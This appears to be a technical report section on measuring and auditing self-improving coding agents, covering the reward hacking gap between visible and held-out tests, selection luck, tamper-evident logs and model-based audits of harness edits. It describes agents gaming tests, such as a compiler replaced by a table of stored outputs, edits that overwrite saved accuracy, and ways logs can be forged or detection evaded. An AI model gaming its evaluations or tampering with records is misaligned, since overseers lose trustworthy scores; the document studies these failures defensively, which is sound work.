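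Each visible test checks one feature on its own, and the held-out tests combine the same features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The specification already requires every combination in the held-out set, and a reference program passes all the tests. For a program *c*, let s<sub>val</sub> be the share of visible tests it passes and s<sub>test</sub> the share of held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues call the difference the reward hacking gap:

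$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{val}}(c) - s_{\text{test}}(c)$$

The agents in SpecBench write programs rather than rewrite themselves, so the results apply to self-improvement searches only by analogy. But the analogy is fairly close, because an outer search loop scores successive versions of each program and selects which one to develop further.

Almost all the agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. For Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, the average gap between the two scores was about 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three search strategies. Gaps were larger on larger tasks. The worst gap was 21 points when the reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 when the program had more than 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the program's length, though length explained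 only about a fifth of the variation.

Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them. The strongest models in the study date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

In one case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex worked on a compiler under AIDE, a search program that keeps a tree of candidate solutions and expands the one with the highest visible score. An early candidate was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later candidate was a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and AIDE selected it. A controller that uses only visible scores would make the same choice and then generate new candidates from the table.

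Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its parts did not share the information that a combined query needs. Zhao and colleagues include such failures in the reward hacking gap, although they do not consider them deliberate. The gap therefore shows how misleading the visible score is, rather than how often agents cheat.

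Adding visible tests helped only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. They suggest that extra tests help an agent that can do the work but lacks the right signal, and may widen the gap when the combined features are too difficult for it.

Human supervision did not remove the problem either. Zhao and colleagues tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had developed against an established suite of over 900 test programs, under continuous human supervision. It scored 97.8% on SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, which the established suite does not check. About half the held-out tests came from that suite, so the gap on unfamiliar tests was probably larger.

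An earlier study by the same group, included in the appendix, shows that such a gap can widen as a search continues. The agents optimised small programs for graphics processors. The visible measure was each program's speed in isolation, and the private measure was the speed of training a whole AI model that used it. The difference between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a private gain grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

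The researchers also asked the agents to review their own progress for signs of reward hacking. When the agents did this after each visible improvement, the share of tasks with a visible gain but no private gain fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second benchmark, of algorithm problems, the same method raised that share from 44.1% to 64.8%, so self-review is a poor substitute for a held-out test.

### How selection wears out a hidden test

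Held-out tests are informative in SpecBench because the search never uses them to choose a program. A controller that selects parents by their scores on held-out tests loses this advantage, even if no agent learns anything about the tests.

Suppose a search produces 80 variants, none of them any better than the others. Each has a true pass rate of 40%, meaning the rate it would achieve over an unlimited supply of similar tasks. The controller scores each one independently on 50 tasks. Chance alone spreads the scores around 40%, with a standard deviation of

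$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{50}} \approx 0.069,$$

or about seven percentage points. The highest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. The expected best score is therefore about 0.40 + 2.43 × 0.069 ≈ 0.57. The search appears to have found an agent that solves 57% of tasks, but on new tasks the same agent would solve about 40%.

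The following table gives the expected best score for other search and test sizes, again assuming every variant has a true pass rate of 40%.

| Tasks per variant | 10 variants | 80 variants | 1,000 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51% | 57% | 62% |
| 200 | 45% | 48% | 51% |
| 500 | 43% | 45% | 47% |

Larger tests help, but four times as many tasks are needed to halve the error. More variants make it worse, though slowly.

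In a real search, some variants are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Suppose the variants' true pass rates have a standard deviation of five points and the test adds a random error with a standard deviation of seven. If both follow a normal distribution, the genuine share of a lead is on average 5² / (5² + 7²), or about a third. A variant that scores 17 points above the average would then be about six points better on average. Related variants that attempt the same tasks tend to succeed and fail together, which reduces the role of luck in comparing them. Their scores will still overstate their pass rates on the full benchmark if the chosen tasks happen to be easier than the rest.

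Luck also affects which code the search passes on. Under the DGM's selection formula, a childless variant that scores 57% by luck is about two and a half times as likely to be the next parent as another that scores 40%.

Repeating the whole search does not reliably expose the inflation. In the example with 80 variants and 50 tasks, the best score would typically vary by only about three points between searches. Several inflated results could therefore look like a consistent finding. So the DGM's three repeat runs on Polyglot, which had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, are weak evidence that the scores would hold up on other tasks.

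Zhang and colleagues' best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so the agent's score on the rest was presumably a little lower still. Possible reasons for the drop include selection luck and overfitting. The agents' modifications drew on logs from the same 50 tasks, so they may have suited those tasks better than others.

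The 50 tasks could also have been easier than average. The starting agent's score of 14.0% on them, against 14.2% overall, does not suggest this, but 14.0% is only seven solved tasks. The drop could even be due to chance, without any selection effect, since an agent with a true pass rate of 30.7% would score at least 38% on 50 random tasks about one time in six. The data are too limited to distinguish these explanations. The full-benchmark score was still more than twice the starting agent's, so most of the improvement was real.

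Wahi saw a larger drop when adjusting a model that rates software. The model matched the reference scores 80% of the time on the 15 software directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the time on all 54. Some of the drop may come from a change of grader, because human engineers scored 15 of the directories and another model supplied the reference scores for the other 39.

### Retesting finalists and rationing scores

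The simplest remedy is to retest the finalists on tasks that weren't used to choose them, and to report only the new scores. The DGM partly does this on SWE-bench, where it tests the most promising variants on 200 tasks instead of 60, but the 200 include the original 60. If luck raised a variant's score on the first set by ten points, it still raises the combined score by three. Counting only the 140 new tasks would remove the bias from the first round without any extra testing.

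Choosing among the finalists introduces a smaller bias. If five variants all have a true pass rate of 40% and each attempts 200 fresh tasks, the highest score will be about 44% on average. A final set of tasks, used once and only on the winner, gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's pass rate.

Retesting is most informative when it also changes the conditions. When Zhang and colleagues moved their best SWE-bench agent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3-mini, it scored 33.0%, compared with 23.0% for the starting agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 59.5% and 19.0%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini beat the starting agent by only 1.3 and 1.2 points when moved to the two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of general improvement, but the Polyglot agent's small gains with the Claude models could easily be chance. On SWE-bench, the Polyglot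 agent scored 24.5%, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

The final set has to be large enough to be useful. Wahi divides the test cases once at the start, hides one part from the agents that propose changes, and releases only its overall pass rate. In the largest example, one round of optimisation raised the score by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers gains this similar unlikely to be a coincidence. But the held-out gain amounts to two additional passes, and repeated runs of an unchanged system could differ by one. Most of Wahi's other held-out sets had between four and eight cases, and Wahi does not use a held-out set for collections of fewer than 20 cases.

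Using new tasks for each generation would stop luck from accumulating, since a variant that happened to suit one set would next be tested on another. But scores would be harder to compare, because a child might outscore its parent only by receiving easier tasks. The controller would therefore have to test both on the new set, roughly doubling the amount of testing. Drawing random subsets from a large private pool takes less work than writing new tasks each time, but the pool also gradually becomes less reliable as its tasks are reused.

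New tasks also help because a model may have seen a public benchmark's answers during training, and hiding the answer file does not stop it from using what it has memorised. Zhang and colleagues think SWE-bench is probably in the training data of many models, and they chose Polyglot partly because it is less widely used.

Researchers can also release less precise scores. If an agent sees results rounded to the nearest ten points, it learns less about individual test items from small changes to its code. The controller can still use exact scores internally. Rounding does not remove selection luck, because a lucky 57% becomes 60%, which is still well above 40%. Recognising a new best variant only when it wins by a clear margin would filter out more luck, but it would also reject many of the small, genuine improvements that a search depends on.

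*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduced a more systematic approach, designed for data analysts who repeatedly check new ideas against the same data. The method uses two sets of items from the same source, a training set that the analyst can examine freely and a hidden holdout. For each new idea, a program compares the idea's scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training score. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one use from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold so that the analyst cannot locate it exactly.

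When the two scores agree, the analyst learns almost nothing new about the holdout. The program can therefore answer very many questions, provided only a few involve overfitting. Once the budget runs out, the researchers need a new holdout.

This method would be hard to apply to a self-improvement search because the test sets are small. With 50 tasks in each set and a pass rate of 40%, the difference between an agent's two scores would have a standard deviation of about ten points from chance alone. The threshold would have to be around 20 points to avoid wasting the budget on random differences, and an agent could then overfit by 15 points without triggering it. The method also requires both sets to come from the same source, so it would not work directly with tests like SpecBench's, where the held-out items are deliberately harder. Its guarantee covers only information revealed by the scores,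 so it would not protect against an agent that found the answer file.

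## Tamper-evident records of each lineage

Anyone judging a search's best score needs a reliable count of the attempts, because luck can inflate the best score more as attempts increase. They also need to know which code produced the score, which test it ran on and which ancestors it inherited from. An ordinary log can supply all of this if everyone who can write to it is honest and careful. A tamper-evident log also reveals later changes to its entries, but it cannot show that an entry was true when it was written.

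### What the record of one variant contains

To reconstruct a variant's history, a researcher has to rebuild the agent, repeat its evaluation and find out what allowed it to reproduce. Several of the fields below contain a fingerprint, or hash, which is a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes.

| Field | What to store | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
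| Parent | Fingerprint of the parent's own entry | A reviewer traces the code to the wrong ancestor |
| Code change | The exact patch | A summary leaves out a harmful line |
| Container image | Fingerprint of the image, since labels such as "latest" can move | A different library changes the agent's behaviour |
| Model version | Dated version of the model in each role | A better model looks like a better harness |
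| Evaluator version | Fingerprints of the scoring code and task list | Scores from different tests look comparable |
| Random seeds | Seeds for choosing parents and tasks | Nobody can repeat the controller's draw |
| Scores | Result of every task in every attempt | The best of several attempts looks like the only one |
| Approval | Approver, time, and fingerprint of the approved patch | Approval of one patch passes for approval of another |

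The log needs more than one field for the model, because a run can use different models for different jobs. In the DGM's Polyglot experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet modified the agents and o3-mini solved the test tasks. Zhang and colleagues' README is a good example of how to specify the evaluator, since it has users install one exact saved version of SWE-bench. Seeds are useful for the controller's choices but less useful for the agents, because a hosted model may answer the same request differently even with a fixed seed. The log should therefore include the model's replies too.

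The approval field needs the most care, because an approval that mentioned only "variant 57" would still look valid after someone had replaced that variant's code. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a log in which each entry can record who approved an action, the request that person saw and the time. It also recommends a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action.

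Failed variants need entries as well. The DGM's archive leaves out variants that can no longer edit code, so a reader who saw only the archive would underestimate the number of attempts.

By extrapolation, a search that retrained its model could log a fingerprint of each weight file. The fingerprint would identify the file but would not show how retraining had changed the model.

### Traceable and tamper-evident archives

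Zhang and colleagues describe traceability of self-modifications as one of the DGM's safety measures. The archive lets a reader follow any agent back through its ancestors, which helps in diagnosing mistakes. But the program saves its output in an ordinary folder by default, and its README has no mention of signatures or a hash chain. Someone with write access to such a folder could change a score without leaving a trace in the file.

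Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep a log that the software only adds to, and one of these includes a checksum, but the software itself computes it. A language model made these judgements from the source code. A second model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that met the standard, though the human spot checks did not cover this property.

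A tamper-evident archive for a self-improvement search still seems to be only a proposal. Dai and colleagues tested their design on ordinary coding agents, and Bindschaedler and colleagues used mostly synthetic workloads.

### Hash chains

A hash chain links the entries of a log so that a change to one entry disturbs every later fingerprint. The logger uses a hash function *H*, which turns any amount of data into a fingerprint of fixed length. It computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

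$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, \text{entry}_i)$$

The chain starts from an agreed value h<sub>0</sub>.

For a toy example, suppose each entry is just a score, h<sub>0</sub> is 0, and *H*(*a*, *b*) is the last three digits of 7*a* + 13*b*. Three variants score 20, 30 and 40, and a forger then changes the second score to 60.

| Entry | Original score | Original fingerprint | Score after the forgery | Recomputed fingerprint |
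|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 260 | 20 | 260 |
| 2 | 30 | 210 | 60 | 600 |
| 3 | 40 | 990 | 40 | 720 |

If the forger changes only the score, a verifier who recomputes the second fingerprint gets 600 instead of the logged 210. If the forger also replaces 210 with 600, the third fingerprint no longer matches, even though the third score is unchanged. With this toy function, anyone can invent another entry that has the same fingerprint. A real log would use a function such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit fingerprints and for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

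The forger could also recompute every fingerprint from the altered entry onwards. The log would then be consistent again, and only someone who had kept the original 990 would know that 720 was wrong. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that runs on a separate machine and controls what agents may do. To guard against this kind of forgery, it lets operators copy the latest fingerprint to outside storage that accepts only new entries. Without that copy, a person with enough access could rewrite the whole log undetected.

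A search's lineages branch, but its log can be a single chronological chain. If each child's entry includes the fingerprint of its parent's entry, the log establishes both the family tree and the order of events.

### Merkle trees and checkpoints

A verifier checking one entry against a chain's latest fingerprint has to process every later entry. This is easy for 80 variants, but the log may also hold every model call. If each variant attempted 60 tasks with 20 calls each, 80 variants would produce 96,000 entries.

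A Merkle tree shortens the check. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines one for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. The logger fingerprints each entry, then combines neighbouring fingerprints in pairs, repeating this until one fingerprint, called the root, covers the whole log. It adds different prefixes to entries and combined fingerprints so that nobody can pass off one as the other.

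Take their example of a log with seven entries, numbered 0 to 6. Let f<sub>3</sub> be the fingerprint of entry 3 and f<sub>0–3</sub> the combined fingerprint of entries 0 to 3. An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to the log. For entry 3, the logger supplies f<sub>2</sub>, f<sub>0–1</sub> and f<sub>4–6</sub>, and the verifier computes, leaving out the prefixes:

$$f_{2-3} = H(f_2, f_3), \quad f_{0-3} = H(f_{0-1}, f_{2-3}), \quad \text{root} = H(f_{0-3}, f_{4-6})$$

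If the result matches the known root, entry 3 is in the log, and the verifier has not needed to see any other entry.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with the same entries as an earlier version. Suppose an auditor saved the root, f<sub>0–3</sub>, when the log had four entries. When the log has seven entries, the logger sends f<sub>4–6</sub>, and the auditor combines it with f<sub>0–3</sub> and compares the result with the new root. If someone has changed any of the first four entries, the comparison fails.

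The proofs grow very slowly with the length of the log. According to *Right to History* (2026), which applies this kind of log to agents' actions, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed in 2009 that a proof for a log of 80 million events takes about 3 KB. With a plain chain of the same length, a verifier would need 40 million later fingerprints on average, or more than a gigabyte at 32 bytes each.

Inclusion proofs also suit a search with a hidden evaluation. A laboratory can prove to an outsider that it logged a particular score without disclosing the test items in other entries. The design by Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypts the content of each event under its own key, so the laboratory can reveal three events out of a thousand. The logger should mix a secret random value into short content before fingerprinting it. Otherwise, an agent that has the fingerprint of a pass-or-fail result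 can fingerprint both possibilities and see which matches.

A checkpoint is a signed statement of the log's length and root at a given time. An outside party keeps the checkpoints and requires the laboratory to provide consistency proofs between them. If the laboratory rewrites an old entry, it can no longer produce a valid proof.

A dishonest logger can keep two versions of the log and show each to a different person, so several outsiders need to compare checkpoints or read them from one public place. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and therefore treat each certificate log as a trusted third party. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the attack by forking a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. Hash chains and Merkle trees alone detected none of the forks, because both versions were internally valid, but comparison with published roots detected all ten.

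They published the roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. At the prices they assumed, publishing a checkpoint every 100 events would cost about $6,885 per 100,000 events on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They consider this worthwhile only when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral record keeper. A laboratory running a search could instead send its checkpoints to another institution.

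Tamper-evident recording needs little computing time or storage. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the full system used a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record an event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Preparing a signed checkpoint added around 30 milliseconds to every hundredth event. At those rates, 96,000 events would need less than a minute of processing and about 50 MB, in a search that may run for two weeks. Five recorded runs of a real coding agent showed the same pattern, but they contained only 38 events.

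### False entries and missing entries

A hash chain preserves false entries as reliably as true ones. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives the example of a mostly harmless code change in which two lines replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. A logger that reads the saved value will hash 1.0, and every later check will confirm that nobody has altered the entry.

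Dai and colleagues produced the same failure deliberately. They added a hash chain to the record kept by a coding agent's harness, then made the harness write false records in 28 runs. In half of the runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for tamper-evident records. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records and gave the originals and the altered copies to different readers. The best of three language models flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals as altered. A human panel flagged 37% and 10%, respectively. The researchers had first refined the changes until a strong model could not pick out the altered copies, so clumsier changes would probably be easier to spot.

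Missing events are even harder to detect. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this by comparing two possible histories. Suppose a laboratory claims that every evaluation used the approved scoring code, and its log supports this. In one history, the log is complete. In the other, the laboratory also ran an evaluation with altered scoring code and never recorded it. The log is the same in both histories, and its signatures and outside checkpoints are valid in both, because checkpoints cover only the entries that the laboratory submitted. An auditor with no other evidence cannot tell which history occurred, and so can neither confirm nor reject the claim.

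The proof does not apply if an independent record would have shown the missing evaluation. Zhao therefore recommends that a second system also record every important type of action, such as a gateway that all those actions must pass through. In a search, the auditor could compare the log with the proxy's record of model calls, the sandbox software's list of containers and the model provider's bill. Refuting the laboratory's claim takes less evidence, because a single authenticated evaluation with the wrong scoring code would disprove it, however many other entries were missing.

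Records can also lose events without anyone being dishonest. The research agent SWE-agent asks its model for one tool call at a time. Dai and colleagues found that when the model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and records neither it nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls the model had made, mostly for this reason, and nothing in the records showed that calls were missing.

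A controller can catch some omissions by logging each evaluation before it runs. If the evaluation crashes, or somebody abandons it after a disappointing result, the log has a start entry but no finish entry. This would not catch an evaluation that somebody ran without the controller.

### Deleted entries and stolen keys

An entry in a hash chain is protected only by the entries after it. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of ten positions but missed them at the final one, which has no entry after it. A forger can also delete the last fifty entries and leave a shorter chain that still verifies. Only someone with a checkpoint or a copy that covers the deleted entries can prove the loss.

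The vulnerable period therefore depends on how often the logger sends checkpoints. At one event per second, a checkpoint every 100 events leaves up to 100 seconds of entries exposed, and one every 1,000 events leaves up to about 17 minutes. The DGM produced a variant about every four hours on SWE-bench, so a checkpoint after each evaluation would add almost no overhead, although a forger could still delete entries from the evaluation in progress. The outside party must also watch for late checkpoints, because an operator who wanted to rewrite recent entries could delay sending one. The controller could wait for the outside party to confirm a variant's checkpoint before using that variant as a parent.

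Signatures do not stop a forger who holds the signing key, because the forger can change an entry, recompute the later fingerprints and sign the new version. In 1999, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a partial remedy in which the logger derives a new key after each entry and erases the old one. Earlier keys cannot be computed from the current one, so an intruder who takes over the machine gets the current key but cannot forge entries from before the break-in. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealed records of agent runs, lists this scheme among its forerunners.

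The intruder can still write false entries afterwards, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit for their own system. The scheme also assumes that the logger was honest at the start. If it secretly kept its first key, it could derive all the later ones and forge the whole log.

The signing key should be on a machine that the variants cannot reach. This protects the log from the agents but not from the machine's operator. A forgery by the operator would still conflict with checkpoints held elsewhere, and sometimes with other records of the same events. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls, which exactly matched the researchers' own log. A laboratory running an open-weight model on its own hardware would not have this independent copy.

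### Recording from outside the agent's code

A logger inside the harness can record only what the harness passes to it, and in a self-improvement search the agents rewrite the harness. Dai and colleagues instead record events at two points that a harness cannot avoid. A proxy logs every request to the model and every reply, and a monitor logs the processes that start and the files that change. A separate program then compares these logs with the harness's own record. If the logs contain a reply that the harness's record lacks, the harness left it out. Text that appears only in the harness's record was either invented or altered.

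This comparison caught all 28 of the deliberately false records that had passed the hash-chain check. In a stricter test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs began, and the program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Each run could reach the network only through the logging proxy, so the harness had no unrecorded route to the model. The ledger needed about as much storage as the records it checked, but the researchers' version used nearly three times as much because it saved some files more than once.

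Both observation points proved necessary. In 14 runs, the researchers arranged for any failing test output to be changed to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The proxy logged the false result because the harness had sent it to the model. The monitor separately logged the exit code, a number that a program returns to report success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

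The outside ledger also has gaps. A harness never sends its last tool output back to the model, so the proxy cannot reveal a change to it, and the monitor sees only the exit code. Dai and colleagues gave a language model the comparison rules and asked it to add false statements that would escape detection. The 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded. A one-line change then allowed each logged sentence to account for only one sentence in the record. This stopped all 50 attempts in the next round but caused false alarms on two of 21 clean records from one harness.

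The comparison would be harder in a self-improvement search. It needs a short set of rules for each record format. Dai and colleagues had only five formats, but a variant in a search can change its log format in any generation, as the DGM variant that removed its tool-use markers did. A search could avoid this problem by treating the outside ledger as the official record and the variant's own log as unverified notes.

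Scores also need to come from outside the agent's container. In the documented Hyperagents loop, which uses a shared container, an agent's edits could corrupt the evaluation report, and an outside logger that copied the report would then preserve the wrong score. The grader should therefore run in its own sandbox and send its scores straight to the log.

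## Auditing inherited code changes for tampering

A log of every patch is useful only if someone reads the patches. A long search can produce a hundred of them, many of which edit several files, so researchers have begun using language models to read them. Wang and colleagues built a test for these auditors, then ran one of the auditors on the published records of five systems, including the DGM and Hyperagents. It flagged at least one edit in most iterations of both the DGM and Hyperagents. However, each flag is a model's judgement, and an unknown share of the flags are false.

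### Where an edit acts and what it violates

An audit covers one harness change, meaning all the edits that a single iteration applied. The auditor gives each suspect edit two labels. One label is the function of the harness in which the fault occurs:

- Execution loads and runs a variant.
- Evaluation turns its output into a score.
- Selection keeps, rejects or promotes variants.
- Recording stores versions, results and decisions.
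- Propagation supplies code, records or memory to later iterations.

The other label is the obligation that the edit violates. The breaches in this table are illustrations.

| Obligation | What must hold | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The score supports the conclusion drawn from it | The scorer accepts any non-empty answer |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what it represents | The saved accuracy is always 1.0 |
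| Procedural integrity | A computation or decision follows its set procedure | A variant retries failed tasks when the rules allow one attempt |
| Authorisation and access | Actions stay within permitted boundaries | A variant opens the held-out answers |
| Protected artefacts and state | Protected files keep their required contents | An edit rewrites a test that guards the harness |
| Provenance | Each item has the correct source, run and version | The archive credits a child with its parent's score |
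| Completeness | Every required item is present when it is needed | A results file omits the failed tasks |

When an edit overwrites the saved accuracy with 1.0, the evaluation has already computed the correct number, but the edit replaces it with a false one in the record. This violates representational fidelity, the obligation to record results accurately.

The auditor assigns either label only by comparing the code before and after the change, regardless of what the agent intended or whether the variant benefited. An edit that accidentally drops half the entries from a log therefore counts as tampering, although most people would call it a bug.

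### Planting edits with known labels

Real harness changes have no verified labels, so they cannot be used to measure how often an auditor is right. Patches written for a test would have labels, but they would lack the clutter that a real auditor has to search through. Wang and colleagues combined the two kinds of change using fault seeding, a software-testing technique in which researchers insert known faults into real programs and count how many a method finds.

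The researchers started with recorded changes from Hyperagents, the DGM and AFlow, a system that searches for better ways to arrange calls to a language model. For each change, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol wrote one to five pairs of edits, guided by real examples of tampering that the researchers had found by hand. Each pair has a tampered edit, which violates a specified obligation, and a benign edit at the same place with the same apparent purpose. In the accuracy example, the benign edit might round the measured value to three decimal places before saving it.

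The same model wrote the planted and original edits, so an auditor cannot tell them apart by style. It could still notice that a planted edit looks out of place among the original ones. That would narrow its search in a way that is impossible in a real run, where nobody has planted anything.

The labels come from the instructions given to Sol, so any edit that didn't follow them would be mislabeled. Wang and colleagues checked a subset of the data by hand.

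The evaluation set contains 1,765 samples for classification and 1,801 for localisation. In classification, the auditor receives the line numbers of an edit and decides whether that edit is tampering. In localisation, it must find the tampered lines. In both tasks, the auditor sees the whole change and the earlier version of every file the change touches.

### How well the auditors did

| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Tampered edits located | Benign controls wrongly flagged |
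|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 49.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained on the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% |

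Finding a tampered edit is harder than classifying one that someone has already pointed out. Luna almost matched Opus 5 at classification but missed a quarter of the tampered edits when locating them. Training the small Qwen model on 1,000 localisation samples raised the share of tampered edits it found to 83.4%, but the trained model also flagged 81.2% of the benign controls, which makes it nearly useless on its own.

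The auditors were much worse at naming the fault. Luna named the correct function for 40.2% of the tampered edits and the correct obligation for 46.0%, with every missed edit counted as an error. Among the edits it caught, the figures were roughly 54% and 61%.

Wang and colleagues chose Luna for the real runs because it was cheap. The localisation test cost $7.90 with Luna and $244 with Sol, and Sol's price was about 14 cents per sample. At that price, auditing all 80 iterations of the DGM's SWE-bench run would cost around $11, while the run itself cost about $22,000. A laboratory auditing its own search therefore has little reason to choose the cheaper model.

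### What the audit found in real runs

Luna used each system's published materials to audit its main self-improvement runs. The systems included ADAS, in which a fixed agent designs other agents, and ScientistOne, an automated research system whose agents edit their workspace but do not evolve their own harness.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent, on average |
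|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

To fill in the last column, the researchers traced each best agent's ancestors and counted the findings in that lineage. Some findings in the DGM and Hyperagents dated from the first ten iterations and were still in the lineage at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. The released ADAS files lacked the information needed to link children to their parents, so nobody could do the same count there. A log with a parent field in every entry would have made it possible.

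Children inherit their parents' code, so findings would build up along any lineage even if they had no effect on the score. The accumulation therefore does not show that selection favours tampering. At the DGM's average rate, three changes would produce 3.5 findings. A better test would compare the rate of findings in winning and losing lineages, but Wang and colleagues do not report this comparison. They describe the inherited findings as active without explaining how they ruled out later repairs, so the totals may include faults that a descendant had already fixed.

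The types of finding differed between systems. In Hyperagents, 59% of findings involved evaluation code, while the most common function in the DGM was recording, at 30%. These percentages are less reliable than the overall counts because Luna often assigned the wrong function in the test. The percentages for AFlow and ScientistOne are also based on only 21 and 17 findings, respectively.

### How many of the flags could be false

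Luna wrongly flagged 6.3% of the benign controls. That sounds low, but one iteration may contain many edits, and a single false flag is enough to mark the whole iteration. Suppose an iteration contains ten benign edits, each with an independent 6.3% chance of a false flag. The probability of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.063)^{10} \approx 0.48.$$

About 48% of clean iterations would then count as tampered. With 15 benign edits, the figure would rise to 62%, close to the DGM's 63.1%, and with 20 to 73%, close to the 73.6% for Hyperagents. Three edits would give 18%, about the same as AFlow. Differences in the size of the changes could therefore, in principle, produce much of the pattern in the table without any tampering.

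Ordinary edits probably attract fewer false flags than the controls did. Sol wrote each control as the partner of a tampered edit, so it sits in the same sensitive place and appears to do the same job. Many real edits only reword a prompt or improve a file viewer, which gives an auditor little reason for suspicion. But real edits can also be careless or ambiguous, while the controls were meant to be clean. The test does not measure how often Luna wrongly flags real edits, because the original code around the planted edits had no verified labels to check its flags against.

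The Hyperagents figures also don't fit the simple calculation. If independent false flags at this rate had produced every finding, an average of 0.94 per iteration would have left at least 38% of the iterations clean, but only 26.4% were. Either some of the findings are correct, or Luna repeatedly flagged the same kind of harmless edit.

The reliability of a single flag depends on how common tampering is. When tampered and benign edits are equally common, as in the planted pairs, Luna's error rates imply that about 92% of its flags are correct. If only one edit in twenty were tampered, the same error rates would make about 38% correct, and a person reviewing the flags would spend most of their time on false alarms. Luna would also miss a quarter of the tampered edits, so the true extent of tampering could be higher or lower than the table suggests.

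Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand to see whether its performance carried over to natural changes, but the paper leaves the details to supplementary materials and gives no result in its main text. Without an error rate from that check, the prevalence figures are best treated as the share of iterations that deserve a closer look.

### Flagged edits and inflated scores

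Even a correct finding does not show that a variant's official score was too high. More than half of the Hyperagents findings concern evaluation code, but Zhang and colleagues state that the agents could not alter the process that evaluated and selected them. Agents also write their own evaluation code, such as the performance tracker that stores each generation's results. An error in that tracker could mislead later generations about what to try next without changing any score the controller used. The official scoring process may not have been fully protected, though, because the documented version of the code keeps the scoring files in a folder that the agents can write to.

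A researcher can determine whether a flagged edit inflated a variant's score by scoring the variant again with a clean copy of the evaluator. If the two scores match, the edit did not inflate the original. To find out whether the variant has only adapted to the test, the researcher also needs tasks that the search never used. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* checks gains on an easily computed measure against held-out tasks across thousands of recorded agent runs. The agents in that study optimise other programs rather than their own harness.

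A laboratory can use an exact comparison, rather than a model's judgment, to check files that no variant should ever change. Before scoring a variant, the search described in *Infinity Machine* (2026) rejects any edit that changes a protected file by even one byte. This check produces no false alarms about whether a file has changed, but it covers only the files on the list and cannot detect a weakness in the protected code itself. Two of the operator's scoring programs in *Infinity Machine* remained exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them.

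### Watching the agent as well as reading its code

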